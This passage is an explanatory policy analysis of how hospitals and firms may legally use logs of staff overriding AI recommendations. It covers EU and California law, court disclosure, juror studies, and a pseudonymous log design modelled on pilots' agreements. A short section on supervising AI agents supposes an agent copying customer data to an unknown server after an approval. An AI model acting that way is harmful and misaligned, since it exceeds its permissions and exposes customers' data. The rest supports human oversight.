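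The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include managing workers, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The hospital's dosing software could fall under the 2028 date if it counts as a medical device. If it only applies rules that people wrote, it falls outside the Act.

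### When software that evaluates staff is high-risk

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* explains that Annex III lists recruitment software as high-risk. The next item in the annex covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to decide on promotion and dismissal. An AI tool that read the override log and rated each doctor's judgement would fit that description, even if the dosing system used only fixed rules.

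How the law applies depends largely on what the software is for. Singh and colleagues propose using capability scores to weight overrides. A supplier might argue that a tool that only produces scores for this purpose doesn't evaluate workers. That argument would fail if the hospital copied the scores into appraisals. By changing the tool's purpose, the hospital could also take on the supplier's legal duties, including risk management and technical documentation.

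The Act imposes none of these duties on a manager who sorts a spreadsheet by override rate, because he isn't using AI, but the doctor at the top of his list may suffer just as much as if an AI system had ranked the staff.

### Reusing a safety log under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the spreadsheet. Under its rule of *purpose limitation*, an organisation that collects personal data for one stated purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. The rule also covers records that identify the doctor as K417 instead of by name, because the hospital can still work out who she is.

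Suppose the hospital told its doctors that the log exists to improve the dosing system, and a manager now wants to use K417's entries in a disciplinary case. Unless she consents or a specific law permits the reuse, the hospital has to decide whether the two purposes are compatible. Article 6(4) lists five things to consider:

| Consideration | The case of K417 |
|---|---|
| The link between the purposes | Both concern prescribing, but one examines a rule and the other a person |
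| The context in which the hospital collected the data | The software recorded her automatically, and the hospital had told her it was for safety |
| The nature of the data | Frank comments, some of which mention patients' health |
| The possible consequences for her | She could lose her job |
| The safeguards | A code hides her name, but the manager wants to remove it |

Most of these count against the manager. Asking the employee for consent is unlikely to help, because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. Even if the hospital finds a lawful ground for reusing the records, it must tell her about the new purpose before it does so.

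Purpose limitation requires an employer to keep to the purpose it announced, but the employer chooses that purpose. A hospital could announce from the start that it will use the log both to improve the software and to manage performance. It would still have to justify the second use as necessary and proportionate, but it could not be accused of adding that use later, and doctors would at least know who might read their reasons for an override.

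A breach of the GDPR also doesn't necessarily keep the record out of court. In 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court heard the case of a foundry worker accused of claiming pay for a shift he hadn't worked. His employer relied on video from a camera at the gate. The court held that judges could consider openly recorded footage of deliberate misconduct even if the employer had not fully complied with data protection law. It added that an agreement between an employer and a works council can't by itself stop a court from considering such evidence. A doctor in Germany might therefore have a valid complaint about how her hospital used its log and still lose her case against dismissal.

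### Protection for people who oversee platforms

The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) protects overseers directly. Article 10(2) gives them "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions. They must also have the authority to override automated decisions.

The protection covers only people whom a *digital labour platform* has assigned to oversee and evaluate its automated systems. Such a platform, for example a ride-hailing or food-delivery company, uses automated systems to organise paid work that individuals do at a customer's request. Suppose a ride-hailing company's software suspends a driver after several complaints, and an employee whose job is to review suspensions finds the complaints false and restores the account. The company may not punish the employee for doing so. This provision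 does not protect a driver who ignores the app's suggested route, although other parts of the directive protect drivers.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) does not help doctor K417 either. It regulates only platforms, which use algorithms as a standard way of organising work, although its preamble recognises that algorithms increasingly do managers' work in businesses generally. If a nurse found shifts through an app that qualified as a platform, Article 10 would protect the person who reviewed the app's decisions about her, but it would not protect the nurse when she overrode a hospital's dosing software.

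The wording gives broad protection to the people it covers. It protects an overseer whether she lets a decision stand or reverses it, so it doesn't make one choice safer than the other. It also has no exception for gross negligence, which aviation's just culture rules do have. National courts may have to decide whether somebody who restores accounts without reading the complaints, or in return for a bribe, is exercising her functions.

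Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until her country does, an overseer at a private company generally can't enforce Article 10 against her employer.

### California's decisions of 30 September 2026

California came close to giving hospital staff a similar protection. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills related to override logs, AB 1979 and SB 947, and vetoed a third, AB 2575.

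AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Hunton, it requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes the duty slightly differently, as ensuring that clinicians do exercise such judgement. The difference could affect how a hospital uses its override log. If the hospital only has to leave clinicians free to disagree, it might do so by keeping managers away from their overrides, but if it has to ensure that they think for themselves, it has a reason to look for those who accept every AI recommendation. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), written about a July version of the bill, supports Hunton's narrower reading because it refers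 to professionals retaining their ability to exercise judgement.

A doctor punished for a sound override could argue that her hospital had failed to take reasonable steps. But violations count as unprofessional conduct, so the Medical Board and other licensing boards handle them, and a finding against whoever broke the law wouldn't necessarily get her job back.

California's SB 947 covers employers in general and takes effect on 1 July 2027. A State Assembly committee analysis describes it as a narrower version of a bill the governor vetoed in 2025. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law more broadly, reporting that employers may no longer rely on AI to decide to fire someone. If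 an employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision, and the employer must give the employee a written notice. The employee can then ask for a description of her own data that the system used. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

The corroboration may be weak, because the reviewer can use the same data that produced the output, as well as personnel files, witness interviews or peer reviews. Suppose software gives a doctor a low score because she overrode 9 of 40 recommendations. A reviewer could count the nine overrides in the log and declare the score corroborated, without asking whether any of them was right. The penalty is $500 per violation, and a court can also order other remedies.

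### The bill that would have protected overrides

AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating against staff who care directly for patients if the employer's decision was "based solely on" their having overridden clinical AI or relied on it. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), left workers' other duties in place, including meeting the standard of care and following their employer's written policies, except policies that required them to accept the software's output. Workers could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law.

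The bill would also have barred companies that developed or deployed the software from arguing, in lawsuits over harm to patients, that a clinician's failure to override it broke the chain of responsibility.

The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored the bill, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). In its fact sheet, *A.B. 2575* (2026), the association argues for clear rules that let clinicians override AI and use their professional judgement without retaliation. National Nurses United adds that developers and employers should not be able to escape liability by scapegoating the person who used the tool. The two parts of the bill complement each other, because a nurse is at risk either way if the hospital can punish her for overriding the tool and the supplier can blame her for not overriding it.

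A coalition of hospitals, physicians and health plans opposed the bill. Its letter, published by the California Hospital Association, warned that "unrestrained authority to override" without review or supervision could harm patients. The association's *Bill Tracker* objects that a hospital could not have acted against a worker even when a patient was harmed. The final text supports this objection only in part, because a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse whose treatment fell below the standard of care. It could not have disciplined her merely for overriding the software, even if the patient was harmed.

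According to Holland & Knight, the governor vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. He also praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to them.

His objection to "solely" is strong, because an employer can nearly always find another reason. Amber Lynch, the NaviHealth employee who missed her length-of-stay target, had also missed paperwork deadlines. Even if the bill had covered case managers, who may not count as providing direct patient care, she would have had trouble proving that her disagreements with the algorithm were the only reason. A new bill could use the easier test in California's general whistleblower law, under which an employee must show that a protected report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision.

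The objection about expertise is harder to assess. The bill expressly excused the commissioner from deciding whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital said it had dismissed a nurse for careless treatment and she said it was for overriding the system, the commissioner would have had to decide whom to believe, which is hard to do without forming some opinion of the care she gave. A panel of clinicians could advise on such cases.

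### Whether SB 947 covers a manager who reads the log

The veto leaves a gap where a person makes the decision. SB 947 defines an automated decision system as a process based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output such as a score. It excludes a "database, dataset, or other compilation of data", which probably covers an override log that only stores entries.

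| How the hospital reaches its decision | SB 947 | AB 2575, if signed |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores the doctor's overrides and the hospital dismisses her on the score alone | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A manager relies mainly on the score | Allowed with corroboration and notice | Forbidden if the overrides are the only reason |
| A manager reads the log and punishes her for overriding | Probably not covered | Forbidden if the overrides are the only reason |
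| A manager reads the log and the patient's record and finds careless treatment | Probably not covered | Allowed |

It is less clear whether a dashboard that ranks doctors by override rate counts as an automated decision system. It produces a simple figure from data analytics, but the law excludes calculators, and a hospital could argue that dividing 9 by 40 is only arithmetic. A doctor must first show that the dashboard is such a system and that the hospital used it to discipline her. The hospital must then prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the dashboard or that it followed the rules.

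She could argue more boldly that, if the dosing software uses AI, its 5 mg recommendation is itself an output. By disciplining her for departing from it, the hospital would be relying on 5 mg as the correct dose, so a human would have to check that it was right before using it against her. The hospital would reply that it is relying on her conduct. No court has settled the point, because the law isn't yet in force.

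Other protections cover only part of the gap. California already forbids health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care. A doctor may therefore have more protection for reporting that the dosing rule ignores frailty than for halving the dose.

### When a court can demand the log

In American federal courts, a party to a lawsuit can generally obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case, and not privileged. An override log that a hospital keeps to run its software will often qualify, because the patient-safety privilege doesn't cover original records and aviation's protections don't apply to hospitals.

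State courts have already dealt with a similar log, the *audit trail*, which shows who opened or changed an electronic patient record and when. In *Vargas v Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to give a patient the audit trail for part of his care. An override log is at least as informative, since it also shows what the software advised.

Proportionality may limit how much of the log a court orders the hospital to hand over. A patient who had a clot after doctor K417 halved her blood thinner would have a strong claim to the entries about her own treatment. She would need a better reason to see every override by all 250 clinicians. But if she argued that the hospital had ignored a faulty rule, a judge might order it to produce all the overrides of that rule, with codes in place of names. A dismissed doctor could ask for the same entries to show that her colleagues had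 also overridden the rule.

An organisation that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records, and American courts can penalise it if it doesn't. The hospital therefore can't solve this by deleting the log at that point. Routine deletion on a schedule set earlier is much easier to defend, provided the hospital suspends it for records that may be relevant to the lawsuit.

European courts can also order disclosure of data collected for another purpose. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a Swedish building company kept an electronic register of on-site staff for tax inspections. Its customer disputed the hours on the bill and asked for the register. The EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR applies to such an order, so the national court must weigh the interests of the people in the register and consider whether disclosing less personal data would be enough, for instance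 by replacing names with codes. It did not hold that the register's original purpose rules out disclosure.

### How mock jurors judge an override

Once the log is in evidence, jurors will learn whether the doctor followed the software. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how that affects their judgement. They gave 2,000 American adults one of four short accounts of a doctor choosing a drug dose. An AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, and participants judged whether the doctor had acted reasonably.

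Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the AI's recommendation when it was standard care. He gained no comparable protection by rejecting a recommendation of unusual care and giving the standard dose. If real jurors reasoned the same way, the doctor who halved the blood thinner would fare worst, because she rejected a standard dose in favour of an unusual one.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), about 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether to side with the patient who sued. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had spotted the problem.

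| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem and the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

Participants sided with the patient far more often when the radiologist had rejected a correct warning than when he had made the same mistake as the software. Jurors may reasonably expect more of a radiologist whom the AI has alerted to a possible bleed, because he has had a better chance to find it, so this result doesn't necessarily show a prejudice against overriding. But he may also have seen dozens of false warnings that week. When the researchers told participants how often the AI's warnings were false, the share siding with the patient fell from 73% to about 49% in the brain-bleed case, but only from 79% to 73% in the cancer case.

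In both experiments, people read a brief account alone and online. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The percentages therefore can't predict how often a doctor would lose. But they give her lawyer a reason to request more of the log than her own entry, because reviewing the other entries can show how often the warning she dismissed was false.

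## Setting up the separation and checking that it holds

A hospital can decide which of its staff may connect an override with a name, and for what purpose, though a court can still order it to produce the log. One workable way to do this is to keep two copies of the log, so that the people who study overrides don't know who made them and clinicians' managers don't see individual overrides.

### Two copies of the log

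The hospital starts with the *operational record*, which names the prescriber because ward staff, regulators and courts may need to know who ordered a dose. The record stays in the prescribing system, where staff may open it when treating the patient.

Each night the software makes a second, *pseudonymous* copy for the pharmacist and the reviewers. A code replaces each name, and the hospital stores the key elsewhere. Anybody who can open patients' records could still find K417's order by its exact time, so the software should turn clock times into intervals, such as "responded after 75 seconds" and "kidney result nine days old", and keep only the month of the decision. Somebody also has to read the comments and remove details that would identify a patient or a colleague. This takes a few hours a month, since there are at most 1,200 short comments.

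The key goes to a gatekeeper outside line management, as in flight data monitoring. First Air's *2016-2019 Collective Agreement #2*, which covers the Canadian airline's pilots, bars the gatekeeper from holding a management post in flight operations or having authority over flight crew. At Morningstar Air Express, a Canadian cargo airline, the pilots' union chooses a gatekeeper and a deputy from among pilots who fly the same type of aircraft, and the company allows two days a month for the work. The hospital's clinicians could elect an experienced colleague as gatekeeper. The hospital should also encrypt the key, because otherwise its database administrators could use it too.

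Managers receive only group figures, and only for groups above a minimum size, such as ten clinicians. A minimum size doesn't protect individuals if the groups overlap. Suppose a ward's 12 doctors made 60 overrides last month, and a separate report gives 51 for the 11 permanent doctors. Both groups are large enough, but anyone can subtract one figure from the other to learn that the one temporary doctor made nine. The hospital should fix the groups in advance and refuse requests for other combinations.

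Group figures can be enough to change behavior. In *Pilots*, a Seattle Times article, Gates quotes an anonymous Alaska Airlines captain on a rule against deploying the spoilers, which are panels on the wings, above 270 knots. The airline told its pilots, without naming anyone, that they had broken the rule 45 times in a month, and the next month they broke it once. This is one captain's recollection, but it shows how an airline can correct a habit without identifying the pilots involved.

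The hospital also needs a date for deleting the key. First Air keeps identifying data in a separate encrypted file for at most 14 days, unless the company and the union agree otherwise. Morningstar's outside data company has 45 days to delete the raw data or the link to a pilot. The hospital needs longer, because it may take a month to learn how a patient fared. It could issue new codes every quarter and delete the old key 90 days after the quarter ends, while keeping the operational record for as long as the law requires. Once the key is deleted, nobody can use the copy to tell whether the same doctor repeated a mistake in different quarters.

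Finally, the hospital logs every access. IFALPA's *Agreement Between Airlines and Pilot Associations*, a model agreement from the international federation of pilots' associations, requires the airline to log each time somebody connects a pilot's identity with flight data. The log shows the flight, the date, who asked, for which department and why, but not the pilot's name. Any attempt to compare crew data with the recordings counts as a connection. The hospital should define access just as broadly, because a manager who can open the order in the operational record doesn't need the key. The software should prompt anyone who isn't treating the patient for a reason and store the answer.

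### Who may see what

*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three groups: people who correct individual outputs in real time, people who redesign or retrain the system, and people who enforce regulations and contracts. The second group often uses aggregate data collected over days or weeks. This supports giving the pharmacist many cases without names, although the framework isn't about discipline.

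| | Operational record, with names | Pseudonymous copy | Group figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Her own entries, and those of patients she is treating | No | Yes |
| Review team | No, only files with the names removed | Yes | Yes |
| Line manager | Only to treat a patient, or after an approved request | No | Yes |
| Personnel department | Only after an approved request | No | Yes |
| Auditor | A sample, to check the copy and the access log | Yes | Yes |
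| Regulator | Whatever its legal powers cover | Whatever its legal powers cover | Yes |
| Court | Whatever it orders | Whatever it orders | Yes |

Operators should be able to see their own entries so that they can correct errors and defend themselves. Under IFALPA's model, captains can get the data from their own flights on request, with exceptions for test and training flights.

A senior doctor who manages a ward often treats patients there too, so the software can't lock her out of the named record. The policy has to forbid her from using its contents in an appraisal, and the access log has to show when she opened the record of a patient she wasn't treating.

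In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 11% of respondents said that outside organisations, such as clients or regulators, had queried or challenged their records. If Morningstar believes the law requires it to release monitoring data, it must first tell the union, which can then contest the request. The hospital could promise its doctors the same notice, and ask a court to accept codes in place of names.

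### How a shift roster breaks the code

Suppose the hospital had left the dates in the pseudonymous copy, and a manager gets hold of it. Code K417 appears on three afternoons in March, and five doctors were on duty each time. The manager has the roster:

| Afternoon shift | Doctors on duty | Who could be K417 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Ahmed, Brown, Costa, Diaz, Evans | All five |
| 15 March | Ahmed, Costa, Evans, Fox, Green | Ahmed, Costa or Evans |
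| 19 March | Brown, Costa, Fox, Hill, Ito | Costa |

The manager didn't need the key to identify K417. If 20 doctors share these shifts and the roster is random, comparing the rosters for three shifts will leave only one possible name about 83% of the time. A clinician at the hospital receives 40 recommendations a month, and the log includes acceptances, so K417 would probably appear on three different shifts within a week or two.

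First Air's agreement guards against this by treating the day of the month and the flight number as identifying data. It also lets the airline remove more fields if the nature of its flying would still identify the pilots. At the hospital, keeping only the month of each override stops people from using the roster to work out who made it, but a rare detail may still identify someone. If one doctor on the ward treats all the transplant patients, the name of a transplant drug identifies that doctor. The hospital can replace the name with a broader drug class, but then the pharmacist may not be able to tell which rule is wrong.

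An *anonymous* copy would have no codes, so nobody could link one doctor's entries to each other. But the pharmacist couldn't tell how many doctors were overriding a rule, or ask K417 what a comment meant, even through the gatekeeper. For a log meant for learning, codes are usually worth the risk, provided the dates have been removed.

Neither method protects a very small team, for the same reason that a monthly figure can expose two captains who share a route. The hospital can merge a two-doctor clinic's entries with those of similar clinics, but it may then miss a fault that affects only one clinic.

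### What the written policy must settle

The arrangement depends on rules that staff can read and enforce. Pilots' agreements contain clauses that a hospital could adapt:

| Question | Clause in a pilots' agreement | Possible rule for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| What may managers use the records for? | First Air: flight safety only | Improving the system, training and staffing |
| What are the exceptions? | First Air, for safety reports: crime, substance abuse, deliberate breaches of regulations, failure to report properly | Crime, intoxication, or knowingly breaking a safety rule without good reason |
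| Who decides whether an exception applies? | First Air, for safety reports: one member chosen by the company and one by the union | One member chosen by managers, one by staff, and a chair from another hospital |
| Must discipline rest on other evidence? | Morningstar: the company may not use the programme's data for discipline | Yes, unless the panel finds an exception |
| What is the remedy for misuse? | Morningstar: the discipline is void, and an arbitrator may add to the remedy | The same |

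First Air's company member can't be somebody who normally disciplines pilots, and the hospital should apply this rule to its own panel.

Some agreements also make an exception for accidents. After a reportable accident or incident, Morningstar's management can see the flight data, but not the voice or video recordings. IFALPA's model allows the airline to use its agreed disciplinary procedures in an accident investigation. A hospital that copied this would remove the protection when a doctor most needs it. It could instead give safety investigators the named record after a serious injury, but still require the panel's approval before anyone uses it for discipline.

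The rule about other evidence needs a definition of "other". Suppose a manager notices K417's override in the log and then interviews the nurses on duty. Their statements are new, but he wouldn't have asked for them without seeing the log. The policy should accept evidence as independent only if the hospital can show that the inquiry began without the log, for instance with a nurse's complaint made before anybody opened the doctor's entries. The access log can help prove this.

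First Air's rule on safety reports goes much further, because it protects the event as well as the report. Once an event qualifies for immunity, the company can't use information from any investigation to discipline the pilot over it. The hospital couldn't offer this for overrides, because the log covers every recommendation. Staff would be immune from discipline over nearly every dose, even if a patient complained.

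The two Canadian airlines also have different remedies for a breach. At First Air, any violation suspends the monitoring programme, and if the company and the union can't resolve it, they must end the programme and destroy the data. This gives managers a strong reason to comply, but the safety information is lost. Morningstar's agreement targets the misuse itself. The discipline is void, a team member who reveals a pilot's identity must leave the team, and data that reaches the company outside the review team is "tainted and inadmissible for any purpose". The hospital should prefer this approach, though a court may not consider itself bound by the clause, as the German foundry worker's case showed.

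Both agreements prevent a pilot from giving up confidentiality without the union's consent. This stops managers from asking a pilot to volunteer his name, which he could not refuse to do without looking suspicious. But it may also stop him from using data that would clear him. The hospital could forbid managers to ask doctors for their names and still let a doctor use her own entries in her defence.

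An employer can withdraw a policy more easily when no union backs it. IFALPA's model agreement stays in force after one side gives notice, until the two sides reach a new one. A hospital without a union could at least promise that entries will keep the protection of the policy they were recorded under, even if that policy changes.

### A manager asks for a name

In April the reviewers report that one doctor on a surgical ward cleared eight maximum-dose warnings in a month with the comment "weight wrong". The ward manager wants to know who it was.

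She applies on a written form, stating which entries she wants, how she intends to use the name, what evidence she has from elsewhere, and why a message through the gatekeeper wouldn't be enough. The gatekeeper enters the request in the access log, where it stays even if the panel refuses it.

On the same day, the gatekeeper checks whether any of the eight patients is still receiving the drug. If so, a pharmacist calls the ward about the dose. This can protect the patient without the manager knowing who ordered the drug.

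The gatekeeper then tells the doctor in writing who has asked about her and why, and encloses a copy of the entries. IFALPA's model requires similar notice when an airline links a pilot to flight data. The doctor explains that the ward's new scales don't send weights to the prescribing software, so the software was using old weights. At First Air, a pilot may decline to meet the gatekeeper. The hospital should let doctors decline too, and shouldn't treat silence as an admission.

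The panel reads the entries, the doctor's explanation and the weights from the patients' charts, with her name removed. The charts show that the software had the wrong weight for six of the patients and the right weight for the other two, where the doctor had assumed that it was wrong again. The panel asks whether an exception applies and, following the test in aviation's Annex 19, whether the benefit of naming her would outweigh the harm to future records.

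It refuses the request, because nothing suggests that the doctor knowingly ordered a prohibited dose. Within five working days, the manager receives the reasons but not the doctor's name. The gatekeeper passes the doctor an offer of coaching, and the hospital connects the scales.

If the charts had shown that the doctor had weighed all eight patients herself and knew the software was right, the panel would have released those eight entries, but none of her other overrides, to the personnel department. Assessors could then have applied the tests of culpability described earlier.

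IFALPA's model has a different balance. Suppose an aircraft descends faster than 2,500 feet per minute below 1,000 feet. If the pilots' representative approves an analysis, the head of flight operations reviews the data without the captain's name and decides whether to proceed. If so, the captain's chief pilot learns the name by telephone and meets the captain, who may bring a representative. Most cases should end there, and the chief pilot may pass the name up only if the event was exceptionally grave. The airline can't act against the captain until it has signed an agreement with the union, although the two sides may agree to ground the captain for up to 30 days.

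A manager therefore learns the name early but can do little with it when acting alone. This may suit a workplace where managers would guess the name anyway. However, it gives the union a veto, at least at that stage, and a hospital must be able to restrict a dangerous doctor's prescribing the same day. The hospital could let its medical director impose a temporary restriction through the gatekeeper, with a hearing before the panel within a week.

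### When the operators supervise AI agents

A company whose engineers approve, refuse or stop the actions of AI agents can keep the same two copies, but it can't always wait for a panel. Suppose an agent starts copying customer data to an unknown server, and the log shows that somebody approved the transfer. Security staff need to know at once whose account it was, because an intruder may have used a stolen password and they may have to lock the account.

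The company should let the security staff on duty look up the engineer's name themselves. The software asks for a one-line reason, records the access and alerts the gatekeeper. Security staff may use the name to contain the incident, for example by locking the account, phoning the engineer and tracing what else the agent did. If the company later wants to discipline the engineer, it has to apply to the panel, as the ward manager did. The company should also tell the engineer about the access, but only once doing so can no longer warn an intruder.

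The gatekeeper should review each use of emergency access within a few days. If security staff used it to look up 40 names in a month with only three incidents, they were probably doing so out of curiosity.

Codes protect engineers less than they protect doctors. Engineers often work in small teams, and the company's code repository may show who accepted each change an agent made, so a file name and a month may be enough to identify the person who refused a command. The company can remove file and project names from the learning copy and combine the records of small teams, but it will have to rely more on rules about how managers may use the records.

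The supplier of the agent may also hold a copy of the log. Under Morningstar's agreement, if an employee of the outside data company reveals a pilot's identity to anyone but the gatekeeper, the airline must have that employee removed from the programme or stop using that company. A company that buys an agent could write the same condition into its contract and forbid the supplier to provide reports on individual engineers.

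An agent usually causes damage after somebody has approved an action, so security staff investigating incidents will look up people who approve actions far more often than people who refuse them. If discipline follows the same pattern, engineers can protect themselves by refusing harmless actions, or by granting a standing permission so that no particular approval carries their name. The panel should therefore judge a careless refusal, such as blocking an urgent security update without reading it, by the same test as a careless approval.

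### Signs that the separation is failing

A dispute at Horizon Air, an American regional airline, shows why the hospital needs evidence that its staff are keeping to the rules. According to Gates, the pilots' union alleged that managers had misused protected monitoring data against the pilots involved in a safety event in summer 2018. The union said the whole monitoring team then resigned, including the company's representatives. The airline's parent company denied the allegation and said the airline did not know who the crew members were. An access log open to both sides could have shown whether anybody retrieved the names, but not whether a manager learned them in conversation.

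*Access audits* should be unannounced, so that nobody can alter the records beforehand. The auditor lists everybody who opened a named record without treating the patient, and compares the list with the approved requests. The hospital can also plant a few entries for fictitious patients, which nobody has a reason to open. Then the auditor should read the year's disciplinary files and ask where each fact came from. A detail such as a doctor responding after 75 seconds almost certainly came from the log.

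Somebody from outside should take part in checking the separation. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) told the FAA that it was critical for the agency to keep reviewing existing monitoring programmes as well as approving new ones. First Air's agreement gives the union's members on the monitoring team the right to run their own random checks on part of the data system.

*Staff surveys* can reveal fear that an access log doesn't show. The people who run the log may not notice the problem, since only 18% of respondents in the survey by Chappidi and colleagues considered reuse of data a concern. The hospital should ask clinicians a specific question, such as "In the past month, have you accepted a recommendation you thought was wrong because of how an override might look?" Asking whether record-keeping has changed their behaviour would be too vague, because the answers would also include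 changes for the better. In the same survey, 22% of respondents said that employees had changed their behaviour, and many described improvements.

The *share of usable reasons* shows whether clinicians are still telling the pharmacist why they override. Each month, reviewers can count how many of the 150 sampled overrides have a reason specific enough to check. If the count falls from 90 to 68, chance is an unlikely explanation, because chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about 1% of such comparisons. But the hospital should check whether it changed the form that month, since that could also explain the drop.

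If the override rate falls after a disciplinary case, the cause could be fear of overriding or better recommendations. The reviewed samples can show which is more likely. Fear should increase the number of wrong acceptances, as in the economic model described earlier, while better recommendations should keep that number level or reduce it.

Near-miss reports are easy to count. Suppose the hospital's staff file an average of 60 a month, but only 38 in the month after the hospital dismisses a nurse. If reports occur independently at a steady average rate, the monthly counts follow a Poisson model, and their standard deviation is the square root of the average, here about 7.7. The drop is then about 2.8 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce 38 or fewer reports in only about one month in 600.

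The workload may still explain the fall. If a closed ward and a holiday cut the number of patients by 37%, the hospital should expect about 38 reports, so the workload would account for the whole fall without any effect from fear. If the number of patients fell by only 10%, it should expect 54, and 38 is about 2.2 standard deviations below that. Real counts also tend to vary more than they would under the Poisson model, because one bad night can produce several reports. If the monthly figures have usually had a standard deviation of 10, a fall from 60 to 38 is 2.2 standard deviations even with a steady workload.

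The hospital should therefore look at the next two or three months and compare the nurse's ward with wards where few people knew her. If reports dropped most on her ward and stay low, fear is the most likely cause. Staff can become afraid even if the dismissal was fair and nobody opened the log. The gatekeeper can then tell them how the case began and confirm that the evidence didn't come from the log. If the evidence did come from the log without the panel's approval, the hospital has to cancel the dismissal under its own policy and tell staff that it has done so.
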